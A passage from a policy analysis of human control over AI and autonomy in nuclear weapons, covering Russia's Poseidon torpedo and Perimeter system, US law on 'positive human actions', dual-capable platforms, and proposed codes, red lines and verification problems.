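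The technical figures are less certain. Poseidon is reportedly 24 metres long and can travel 10,000 kilometres and dive to 1,000 metres. Each submarine can reportedly carry six. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) says that few details are confirmed, but describes a weapon that could make coastal cities uninhabitable with radioactive waves. An expert quoted by Nilsen's newspaper considers it mainly a psychological weapon.

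SIPRI writes that Poseidon "will reportedly operate autonomously", but it is unclear how much it would decide for itself. To cross an ocean alone, it must navigate and perhaps evade pursuers, but it does not have to choose what to attack. If planners give it the coordinates of a port, it probably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that the experts' group adopted in September 2026, just as a ballistic missile does. If it were sent to find a carrier group at sea, it would have to recognize and select ships, much as the radar-hunting munition selects radars.

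### Applying the requirements to an uncrewed torpedo

Suppose Russia sends a Poseidon torpedo to a naval port 10,000 kilometres away at an assumed average speed of 100 kilometres an hour. The voyage would take 100 hours, or just over four days. In theory, the torpedo could meet the requirements for a known target, a limited area, a limited duration and a responsible commander. Whether anyone could recall it would depend on its design.

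A port does not move, so lawyers and planners can study it in advance. But if the explosion was also meant to destroy the surrounding city, the port would fail the Red Cross's stricter test, which allows only targets that are military by nature. A carrier group would pass that test, but the torpedo would have to find it on its own.

Without an area limit, a vehicle with this range could reach any connected sea across half the Earth's surface. Planners could confine it to a corridor ten kilometres wide and have it shut down if it strayed. The corridor would cover 100,000 square kilometres, a thousand times the area of the munition's search box, although most of it would be empty deep water. The corridor would limit only the vehicle's movements, and radioactive water and fallout could spread far beyond it.

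The designers could also make the torpedo shut down after, say, 110 hours. For the radar-hunting munition, such a limit means it attacks only while the commander's knowledge is still current. The port will still be there after four days, but the government may no longer have a reason to attack it. A government that ordered the attack on Monday might agree to a ceasefire on Wednesday, when the torpedo is still two days from the coast.

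It would then need a way to call the torpedo back. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Very low frequency signals reach a few tens of metres and extremely low frequency signals a few hundred metres at best, so a vehicle at 1,000 metres would receive neither. It could rise at set times to listen, but that would make it easier to detect. No public evidence shows whether Poseidon can rise to listen in this way.

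In principle, a slow torpedo is better suited to recall than a ballistic missile, because there are days to send the message instead of half an hour. Its designers must also decide what it does if it receives no message. It could stop 500 kilometres from the coast unless it received a new order, which would put a human decision close to the end of the attack. But Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the two sides have exchanged warheads. By then there might be nobody left to send the order, so a government that wants certain retaliation will have the torpedo continue without one.

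The requirement for a responsible commander is easier to meet, since a president would give the order and a submarine captain would release the weapon. Fewer people would share responsibility than in many drone strikes. The president and captain might be dead when the weapon arrived, but so might people who launch missiles in a nuclear war.

Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, raises similar questions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025), its first long-range flight test took place eight days before the Poseidon test was announced. The missile flies through the air, so seawater would not block a recall signal.

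### Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system

Perimeter, the Soviet last-resort system also called Dead Hand, is better documented than Poseidon in that people who worked on Soviet nuclear command have described it. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel, was an important source for Western researchers. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system still existed and was on duty.

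Accounts of how Perimeter works are harder to check. Borrie describes officers in a bunker who could launch only if their superiors had given permission beforehand. Popular accounts sometimes leave out the officers and describe a machine that would launch by itself. Outsiders cannot verify whether the present version still needs the officers. Su and colleagues write that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation, so they evidently do not count Perimeter as one.

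Rules about how a weapon selects and attacks targets would hardly affect Perimeter, because its targets come from existing war plans and its automation helps determine when a few officers may give the order. The conventional requirements for a time limit and a means of deactivation fit it better. Activation could lapse after 24 hours unless the leaders renewed it, so that nobody could leave the system on by mistake after a crisis. This would weaken deterrence only if an attack cut the leaders off shortly before the deadline and the officers had no time to act.

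### Whether the conventional-weapons treaty can cover nuclear weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is poorly suited to rules on Poseidon or Perimeter. Article 8 lets members propose new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons", which do not include nuclear torpedoes. States could argue that a protocol on autonomy regulates the vehicle and its software, whatever the warhead, and the definition from September 2026 does not mention warheads. But a protocol cannot easily go beyond its parent treaty, and Russia could block any text that did.

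The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion applied the law of armed conflict to nuclear weapons. A commander therefore still has a duty to foresee and limit an attack's effects when the warhead is nuclear, even if the detailed measures discussed in the autonomous weapons talks do not apply.

Some states without nuclear weapons have raised concerns about nuclear-armed autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, which can discuss any kind of weapon. Saalman reports that India, by contrast, asked in May 2025 for any framework on autonomous weapons to exclude uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. Even if such a framework covered nuclear weapons, excluding uncrewed vehicles could leave out Poseidon.

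Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control of nuclear weapons separately from the autonomous weapons talks. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they consider achievable soon because no state is thought to have one in service. Defining "autonomous" would be difficult. If it means that a weapon chooses its own target, Russia could argue that the ban allows a Poseidon aimed at a port. If it means that a weapon travels out of contact with its operators, the ban might also cover nuclear cruise missiles that have been in service for decades, and the states that own them would probably refuse to accept it.

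### The American bill of 2023

Members of the US Congress tried to write a narrower ban into national law. Their bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made federal funding for nuclear launches depend on "meaningful human control". They introduced it in the House on 26 April 2023 and in the Senate on 1 May.

Neither version of the bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Lawmakers instead adopted a policy, in the defence authorization act for 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is weaker than the bill's ban on spending, which Congress could have enforced and which officials would have found harder to explain away than a "should".

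The policy, however, applies to more of the process, since it also mentions the messages that confirm an order is genuine, while the bill was about the launch itself. Neither would prevent a president from ordering an attack because AI had misread a warning. The bill would have required the United States to give up little, since it has no known nuclear weapon that launches itself, but that is also a reason to pass such a law early, before anyone has a programme to defend.

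### One aircraft, two standards

Many weapons can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In the United States, software on such a weapon may fall under the "judgment" standard on a conventional mission and the "in the loop" pledge on a nuclear one. Saalman's survey of China, India and the United States, published in February 2026, includes several such weapons.

The table gives examples from the survey, much of which draws on trade and news reports. For some Chinese weapons, Saalman infers what AI could do but has no evidence that it is installed.

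| Weapon | Reported or possible role of AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter (US) | An AI-piloted experimental drone has flown in formation with it | Tested |
| B-52H bomber (US) | Pods with AI-driven sensors | The air force announced plans in 2023 |
| DF-26 missile (China) | Pattern recognition to help it hit moving ships | Inference |
| CJ-10 cruise missile (China) | Better manoeuvring, targeting and stealth | Inference; its nuclear role is also uncertain |
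| Rafale fighter (India) | Processing images up to 100 times faster than before | Trade reports |

Suppose the US Air Force gives the F-15E software that finds targets, ranks them and assigns some to a drone flying alongside. On a conventional mission, this could be acceptable if the crew understands the software and the commander has set sensible limits. On a nuclear mission, the target comes from the president's order, and the software should not suggest another. The air force could hold the software to the stricter standard on every mission, or have the crew switch off part of it when the aircraft carries a nuclear weapon. Switching it off is cheaper, but a crew that trains with the software every week will have less practice working without it on nuclear missions, where mistakes matter most.

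China and India have not published a comparable pair of standards. Saalman finds it unclear how far Chinese officials distinguish between AI in conventional and nuclear weapons, and Indian officials avoid discussing AI in nuclear weapons.

An adversary usually cannot see which warhead a dual-capable weapon is carrying. Russia's Iskander system, for example, fires short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A government could promise that its autonomous aircraft carry only conventional weapons, but other countries could not check. Su and colleagues therefore say that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every dual-capable platform. Such a ban would close the loophole, but air forces are unlikely to accept it because it would also forbid autonomy on many conventional missions. A ban limited to uncrewed dual-capable vehicles would be easier to negotiate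 and would still cover Poseidon if Putin's description of its warheads is right.

### When conventional drones attack nuclear forces

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden near Russian airbases. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit. According to a Kyiv Post article cited by Su and colleagues, Ukraine trained the drones' AI at an aviation museum.

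People planned these attacks and chose the targets, so the operation probably met much of what the conventional framework requires. It still damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces. Human control of a conventional weapon therefore does not by itself keep a war away from the nuclear threshold, and the choice of targets also matters.

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI connects this to the growing number of drone attacks during the war. Russia did not respond to Spider's Web with nuclear weapons, which suggests that losing some bombers is tolerable for a country that also has submarines and hundreds of land-based missiles. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.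 Leaders of such countries would then have more reason to use their weapons before losing them.

Another danger of damaging a warning radar is that officers may find it harder to recognize a false alarm. In the earlier calculation, a working radar that detected nothing was strong evidence that a satellite alarm was false. A radar disabled by a drone cannot provide that evidence. Other radars may cover part of the gap. If they do not, officers must judge the alarm without one of their best checks on it, during a war in which a real attack is more likely than usual.

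Limits on targets and areas, the most concrete part of the conventional framework, could reduce this danger. The existing proposals are not enough, because an early-warning radar is military by nature and even the Red Cross's stricter rule would allow the radar-hunting munition to attack it. Programmers could remove the signals of such radars from the munition's target library, and commanders could draw search boxes well away from the sites. The army could also launch the munition from more than 75 kilometres away, the farthest it can fly in its 30 minutes, so that it could not reach the radar even if both other limits failed. These limits would not require a nuclear-armed state to reveal how it makes launch decisions or to share control of them.

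Warning radars are well suited to such protection because they are large, fixed and easy to find on satellite images. Mobile missile launchers are poorly suited to it because publishing their positions so that others could avoid them would make them easy to destroy. A rule against attacking anything that looks like a nuclear launcher would also protect every Iskander, including those firing conventional missiles at cities.

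Bombers are a similar case. Russia has used its strategic bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which makes them lawful and urgent targets, and no Ukrainian government would agree not to attack them. Su and colleagues want states to ensure that drones and loitering munitions never attack nuclear infrastructure. This is reasonable for warning radars and nuclear command posts, although a country under attack may object if the same site also directs conventional operations. For dual-capable bombers and launchers, the same rule would require one side to accept attacks it could otherwise prevent.

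## Standards written for nuclear use

Limits on targets can keep a drone away from another country's warning radar, but governments need different rules for what their own warning software may do. Researchers have proposed several, and the US Congress has put one into law. The rules differ in who must act, at which stage, and whether anyone could tell if a government ignored them.

### A pledge, then red lines

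In March 2025 Su and colleagues proposed a standard with two tiers. All nuclear-armed states would promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, as some already have. They would also tell each other, in regular talks or voluntary exchanges of information, in which nuclear systems advanced AI would worry them most. They would aim to agree on technical red lines for particular command or delivery systems. National rules would cover other military systems that affect nuclear weapons, such as missile defences and sensors underwater or in space.

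The proposal combines a broad promise with narrow rules because AI changes quickly and has many uses. Any limit based on a model's technical characteristics could soon be out of date, since newer models can do more with fewer resources. A rule that suits command software may make no sense for early warning. The promise could stay the same while governments revised the red lines one system at a time.

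Su and colleagues leave it to governments to write the red lines. A meeting of experts in Geneva in December 2024 produced one candidate. According to the organizers' summary, GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts thought that neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, should be kept out of military systems, especially nuclear ones, because they are unpredictable. They thought rule-based software could support decisions if people had other sources to check its output against. The organizers add that participants disagreed on several points and that the summary is not a consensus document.

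A ban on neural networks would be easy to state, but it would exclude software that might have recognized the falling rocket body in October 1979. A narrower rule could let a neural network interpret readings from one kind of sensor, but forbid software to merge satellite and radar data before an officer has seen both. This would keep the two sensors independent, which is what makes an alarm from both more convincing than an alarm from one. Either rule would apply mainly to the officials and engineers who design a system, years before any crisis. Other governments would have little evidence beyond the owner's word that the system complied.

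The two tiers resemble an approach from the autonomous weapons talks, where many governments want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Su and colleagues call that approach "similar" to theirs but do not say they borrowed it. They do cite a study of it that SIPRI had published seven months earlier, so the approach probably influenced them.

The original version would set requirements, such as limits on where and how long a weapon operates, even for autonomous weapons it did not ban. In the nuclear version, only the general pledge would apply to a system if nuclear-armed states set no red line for it. A government that disliked strict rules could therefore keep a system free of them by never naming it as a concern.

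In October 2025, Su and colleagues suggested separate talks on human control, which would let diplomats concentrate on specific nuclear functions and systems. A UN body could start by asking governments which risks they consider most urgent. Their paper also lists steps a government could take on its own. Regulators could impose stricter duties on riskier AI, as the European Union does for civilian products. A government could also look for AI failures in a "fail-safe review", an examination of its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, like the one the United States carried out in 2022.

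They also suggest a shutdown switch, like the one technology companies broadly committed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This would suit software that ranks a president's options, because staff could go back to the printed plans. A switch is harder to use on the main warning system, since turning that off during a real attack could leave officers blind, and an enemy would want to find the switch. A government would need to keep running a second system that did not depend on the AI.

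### What UNIDIR has recommended

UNIDIR, often mentioned in discussions of human control, does not set a standard for nuclear command in its recent texts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, its 2025 submission to the UN by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, covers the subject in one short box, which describes the debate without taking a side. It notes that secrecy and complexity make any detailed discussion partly speculative, and that nuclear-armed states face growing pressure to exclude or limit AI in nuclear command. It also reports statements by several of these states that they do not plan to use AI in nuclear decisions.

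The submission makes ten recommendations about military AI in general. One is for the UN, two are for regional organizations, and seven are for national governments and armed forces. None is specific to nuclear weapons, but a few could be useful there.

As part of the UN recommendation, Persi Paoli and colleagues want states to be able to report incidents and near misses involving AI, so that all can learn from them. Sharing reports would give each state more examples of rare events to study. If five countries each had one serious false alarm per decade, a country that saw every report would get a new case every two years instead of every ten. Governments would hesitate to describe weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so they might report only faults they had already repaired.

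The submission also recommends detailed logs of decisions about AI systems, and military rules that hold commanders accountable for an AI system in the same way as for human subordinates. Investigators asked Petrov why he had written nothing down, and a log would have helped them.

UNIDIR returned to the subject with an online briefing on 10 February 2026, before that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The event notice, *The nuclear–AI nexus* (UNIDIR, 2026), lists the topic as AI's implications for the treaty's three aims of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The panel included Alice Saltini, who had helped propose a numerical ceiling on the risk of accidental launch, and an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice contains no findings or recommendations, so it is not evidence that UNIDIR supports any particular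 standard.

### Lin's principles for governments acting alone

Lin expects little from international agreements and writes mainly for officials deciding what their own country should do. The article offers them five principles:

- Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, and governments need to define their role.
- Officials should judge the risks of AI together with the country's weapons, doctrine and command arrangements.
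- Governments are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in nuclear weapons, because nobody could verify them.
- Each government can reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
- AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

The second principle means that the same software can be more dangerous in one country than in another. A government without missiles in silos has less reason to launch on warning, so a mistake by its warning software is less likely to start a war. On this reasoning, British officials could accept a warning program that American officials should reject.

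As an example of where AI could strengthen control, Lin cites the American programme that checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons are reliable, looking for problems such as drug use, money troubles and security violations. AI could scan this information continuously and flag anything worrying for a person to review. It could also help guards identify authorized staff, for instance by the way they walk. These uses come long before any launch decision, and they would help prevent unauthorized access but not false alarms.

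Lin suggests checking for six conditions when choosing among other uses of AI. AI is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies are already using something similar, and if people have time to review the output. It also helps if they can compare the output with a known truth, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if something can limit the damage when it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions, while software that recommends a response to an attack meets hardly any. A neural network that identifies missile launches is a harder case. Engineers can test it against real launches, and officers can do without it if the older system still runs. But officers would have little time to review its output, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

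Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but rejects combining them into a single score because they measure different things. Two sensible officials could therefore apply the list to the launch detector and disagree. The list is still useful because it makes them explain the decision before the military buys the software. Outsiders would learn their reasoning only if the government published it.

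The list has no condition about independent data, and one of Lin's own examples shows that it needs one. Lin writes that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 alarm for a real attack, because the test scenario imitated one. This would be true if the AI received only NORAD's processed data. But the satellites and radars detected no attack that morning, so an AI connected directly to them could have detected that their data contradicted the alarm, as officers did within a minute.

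### "Positive human actions" in American law

Instead of the 2023 bill, Congress adopted the American standard, the principle of "positive human actions", in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025. A positive action is presumably a deliberate one, such as two officers turning their keys. A system that launched missiles unless someone stopped it would not meet the standard, even with a person watching, because that person would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", as those terms are used in the autonomous weapons talks.

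The officials who buy and run the command system have to apply this policy. It concerns what happens after the president has decided. Unlike the US pledge of 2022, it does not cover the warning and advice that come before the decision.

A statute has the advantage of being harder to change than a pledge in a report. The Trump administration could shorten the pledge, but only Congress can repeal section 1638. Members of Congress can also question officials about it in closed hearings and use the defence budget to put pressure on them. Other countries could pass similar laws without negotiating with anyone, though such a law would have little effect where the legislature cannot challenge the leader.

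### A legal code of conduct

*The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a code of 15 rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Six restate legal duties and nine recommend good practice. The code would not be binding, because Crawford thinks a treaty is unlikely given states' reluctance to make new law on security.

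Under the legal rules, each government would set out, in public or classified documents, what it regards as an armed attack and whether it believes it may use force first when one is imminent. Lawyers would take part in every stage leading to a launch, and crews would learn when they must refuse an order. Most of this work would take place in peacetime, which helps because a launch decision leaves no time for legal debate. Publishing these definitions would also make rivals less likely to cross a line by mistake, but nuclear-armed states often keep such lines vague on purpose.

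The recommended practices include the two-person rule for launch decisions and these others:

- Humans are always on the decision chain, and AI never decides to launch.
- Nuclear forces have communications of their own, which conventional forces do not share.
- Nuclear weapons are not in the same place as high command posts or warning sites.
- Nuclear-armed states have a secure hotline with each other.
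- Nobody attacks a nuclear-armed state's high command or retaliates against its NC3.
- A new body monitors compliance.

The rules on separate communications and on attacks depend on each other. As long as most US NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, an enemy in a conventional war has a strong military reason to attack them. If nuclear forces had their own network, the enemy could leave it alone without losing much military advantage. But building one would be expensive, and the United States would lose the backup that shared systems provide.

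Crawford cites the false alarm of 1983 to justify the rule that humans be in the decision chain. The incident is weak support for a rule that requires only a person's presence. Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he knew the system's flaws and had reasons to doubt it, and the rule does not require that the person have such knowledge or reasons.

The model for the code is the Hague Code of Conduct against missile proliferation. Subscribers promise to announce ballistic missile and space launches in advance and to submit a yearly declaration about their missile policies. The Hague Code has 144 subscribing states, including five with nuclear weapons (France, India, Russia, Britain and the United States). Crawford takes this support as a sign that a code for nuclear command could also succeed.

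The comparison gives some reason to expect that many states would join, but less reason to expect that they would comply. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so other countries can tell if a state failed to announce it. Satellites cannot detect whether two people would have to approve a nuclear attack, or whether a lawyer has read the war plan, so the monitoring body would depend largely on what governments chose to report.

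### How the proposals fit a nuclear decision

The table compares the four proposals on the differences that make nuclear decisions hard to fit into the conventional framework.

| Proposal | Few past cases to learn from | A national leader decides | Minutes to decide | Dependence on warning systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge and red lines | A red line can apply without a test record | Each country decides who "the human" is | Helps only if states restrict AI that shortens the decision | Helps if states set red lines for warning systems |
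| Five principles | Favour tasks with results that people can check | Take account of each country's forces and command | Favour uses that leave time for review | Point out the danger but set no limit |
| Section 1638 | Applies without a test record | Assumes that the president decides | No help | No help |
| Code of conduct | No rule on sharing false alarms | At least two people must agree | A hotline, but no minimum time | Keeps humans on the decision chain and forbids attacks on the system |

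The red lines appear to address warning systems best, partly because nobody has written them yet. Governments could agree on a strict rule about merging sensor data, or on one so mild that no existing program would break it. Section 1638 helps least with time and warning, but it is the only one of the four standards that is already law.

None of the four proposals guarantees a leader a minimum amount of time to decide, so a government could follow all of them and still give its leader seven minutes. Lin comes closest by noting that a country without silos would not need to fire missiles on warning, but leaves open whether any country should give up its silos.

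### Whether anyone could check

Installing AI does not necessarily change a weapon's appearance, so it can be hard to detect from outside. Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it is even harder to find out how much AI influenced a decision and what the humans contributed. They consider it practically impossible to get the necessary access to nuclear systems, even between governments that cooperate.

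Lin contrasts this with earlier arms control, when satellites could detect a country building silos and submarines or testing missiles. Inspectors inside a command centre would have to read the running code, and a determined government could disguise its purpose.

Letting inspectors see only some of the systems would not help much. Suppose a treaty allowed them to examine ten of the roughly 250 systems in US nuclear command, and one of the 250 contained forbidden software. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 4 per cent chance of picking that system. The owner could also remove the software before the visit and reinstall it afterwards.

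Lin concludes that governments should not rely on such agreements. Twenty specialists were more hopeful at a July 2026 workshop held by Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which summarizes their views without claiming consensus, argues that verification problems should not delay agreement on core norms. One such norm is that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

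Which view is right probably depends on what a government would gain by cheating. Secretly using AI to track a rival's submarines would give it a military advantage, so an unverified ban on this would be worth little. But a government that secretly let unreliable AI interpret its own missile warnings might save a minute or two while risking a nuclear war by mistake, so it has its own reasons to keep a promise not to do this.

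Some of the measures in the Pugwash summary would be easier to check than a general limit on AI. One is a technical interlock, a device that blocks the next step until some condition is met. It might stop a launch message from leaving the command centre until two people had entered codes. If the interlock were separate hardware, an inspector could test it without reading the surrounding software, although the owner might still be able to bypass it.

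The specialists also suggested restricting silent software updates, which change a system without its users' knowledge. Such updates can invalidate earlier test results, and an officer may go on trusting a program that no longer behaves as it did in training. Foreign governments could not verify compliance with this rule, but a country's own auditors could compare the running version with the one they had approved. The Geneva experts recommended that each country regularly inspect and audit its own AI in nuclear command.

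Governments can also regulate behaviour that others can observe. In their October 2025 paper, Su and colleagues point to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. A warship's crew could notice a dangerous manoeuvre without inspecting the other ship's equipment. A modern agreement could require uncrewed underwater vehicles to keep away from missile submarines, whatever software guides them. It would be harder to enforce than the earlier agreements, because submarines stay hidden and a government would not want to reveal where its own had been followed.

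### Where governments could negotiate

No existing forum suits the subject well. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons excludes nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes have discussed AI in nuclear command among themselves, but Su and colleagues reported in March 2025 that these talks had been stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not part of the talks, and the five may worry that limits on them alone would give those four an advantage.

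The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are more open, and four nuclear-armed states endorsed the 2024 text. Another possibility is Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal initiative that the United States launched. Officials from more than 40 countries take part, including nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT. Su and colleagues doubt that it could reach a consensus, but think participants might speak frankly there about how a crisis could escalate out of control.

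In March 2025, Su and colleagues at SIPRI thought a separate platform for AI and nuclear weapons could be a valuable step. By October they considered one unrealistic, given the lack of trust between nuclear-armed states and the large differences in their military AI. They now prefer to develop ideas in existing forums and later take them to the five recognized nuclear powers or a new UN group.

Standards could also start with a smaller group. Australia, Britain and the United States already work together on military AI, and might agree on how to test it for uses that affect nuclear decisions. Other countries could adopt those tests later. This is the easiest route because allies trust each other enough to share some data, but China and Russia would have little reason to accept tests that their rivals had designed. The Geneva experts proposed a more modest start, in which the five recognized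 nuclear powers would add terms about AI in nuclear command to their joint glossary of nuclear terms. This might at least show whether all five mean the same thing by "human control".

The choice of forum also affects who can object. Some states without nuclear weapons believe that talks on reducing nuclear risks make possessing the weapons seem normal and draw attention away from disarmament. In the UN's disarmament bodies, these states can insist that any text also call for abolition. Resolution 80/23 does so, but six nuclear-armed states voted against it. Su and colleagues suggest doing the preparatory work outside these bodies and without the label "nuclear risk reduction", but a new label is unlikely to change the minds of the states that object.

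Crawford replies more convincingly that a code limiting nuclear use to extreme circumstances could make the world safer as long as some states refuse to give up the weapons. This is a good reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't settle who should take part. Nuclear-armed states could negotiate red lines among themselves, since only they know their systems, and then report to the General Assembly, where other countries could question them and keep asking for disarmament. They might refuse to report anything useful, but outsiders would still learn more from a public refusal than they usually can about nuclear command.
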